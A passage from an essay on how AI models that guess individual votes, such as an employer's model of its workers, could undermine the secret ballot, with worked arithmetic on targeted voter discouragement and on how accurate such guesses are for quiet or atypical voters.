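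Even a prediction made before the vote puts pressure on people to change the behavior it is based on. Workers who want a promotion could still vote freely, but they would have a reason to praise the mayor online and stay away from the challenger's meetings.

The guess could also help swing the election. Suppose the mayor's campaign can discourage 100 people from voting. If it picks them at random, the mayor loses about 60 votes and the challenger loses about 40. If it picks them from the 430 people labelled as the challenger's voters, the challenger loses about 79 votes and the mayor loses about 21, a net gain of 58 for the mayor. Holtdirk and colleagues mention this kind of campaign as a possible misuse of their methods.

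Party, place and age arguably made most votes guessable long before AI. If half of the workers live in a district where 80% vote for the mayor, and the other half in one where 40% do, guessing from their addresses alone is right 70% of the time. If nine in ten people who have declared a party vote for it, guessing from the declaration is right 90% of the time, which is better than the model. An employer in a small town has probably always had a fair idea of who votes for whom.

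This reply seems right about people who make their politics obvious, since a model adds almost nothing to what they have already said. It is weaker for those who keep quiet. An address places them in a district with thousands of others, but a model could combine it with what they buy, read and like, and could do so for a whole workforce at little cost. The studies that predicted political attitudes from Facebook likes suggest that nobody would have to ask workers about their politics. But 85% is probably too high for a worker who says nothing about politics, because the American voters in Qi and colleagues' study had stated their ideology.

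People who vote differently from what their family, neighbours or employer expect have the most need of a secret ballot. Current models are likely to be worst at predicting these voters, since models exaggerated the gap between men and women in the American results and missed the rebels in the European Parliament. Someone who votes for the challenger but looks like a typical supporter of the mayor would probably be among the 60 people the owner's model misses.
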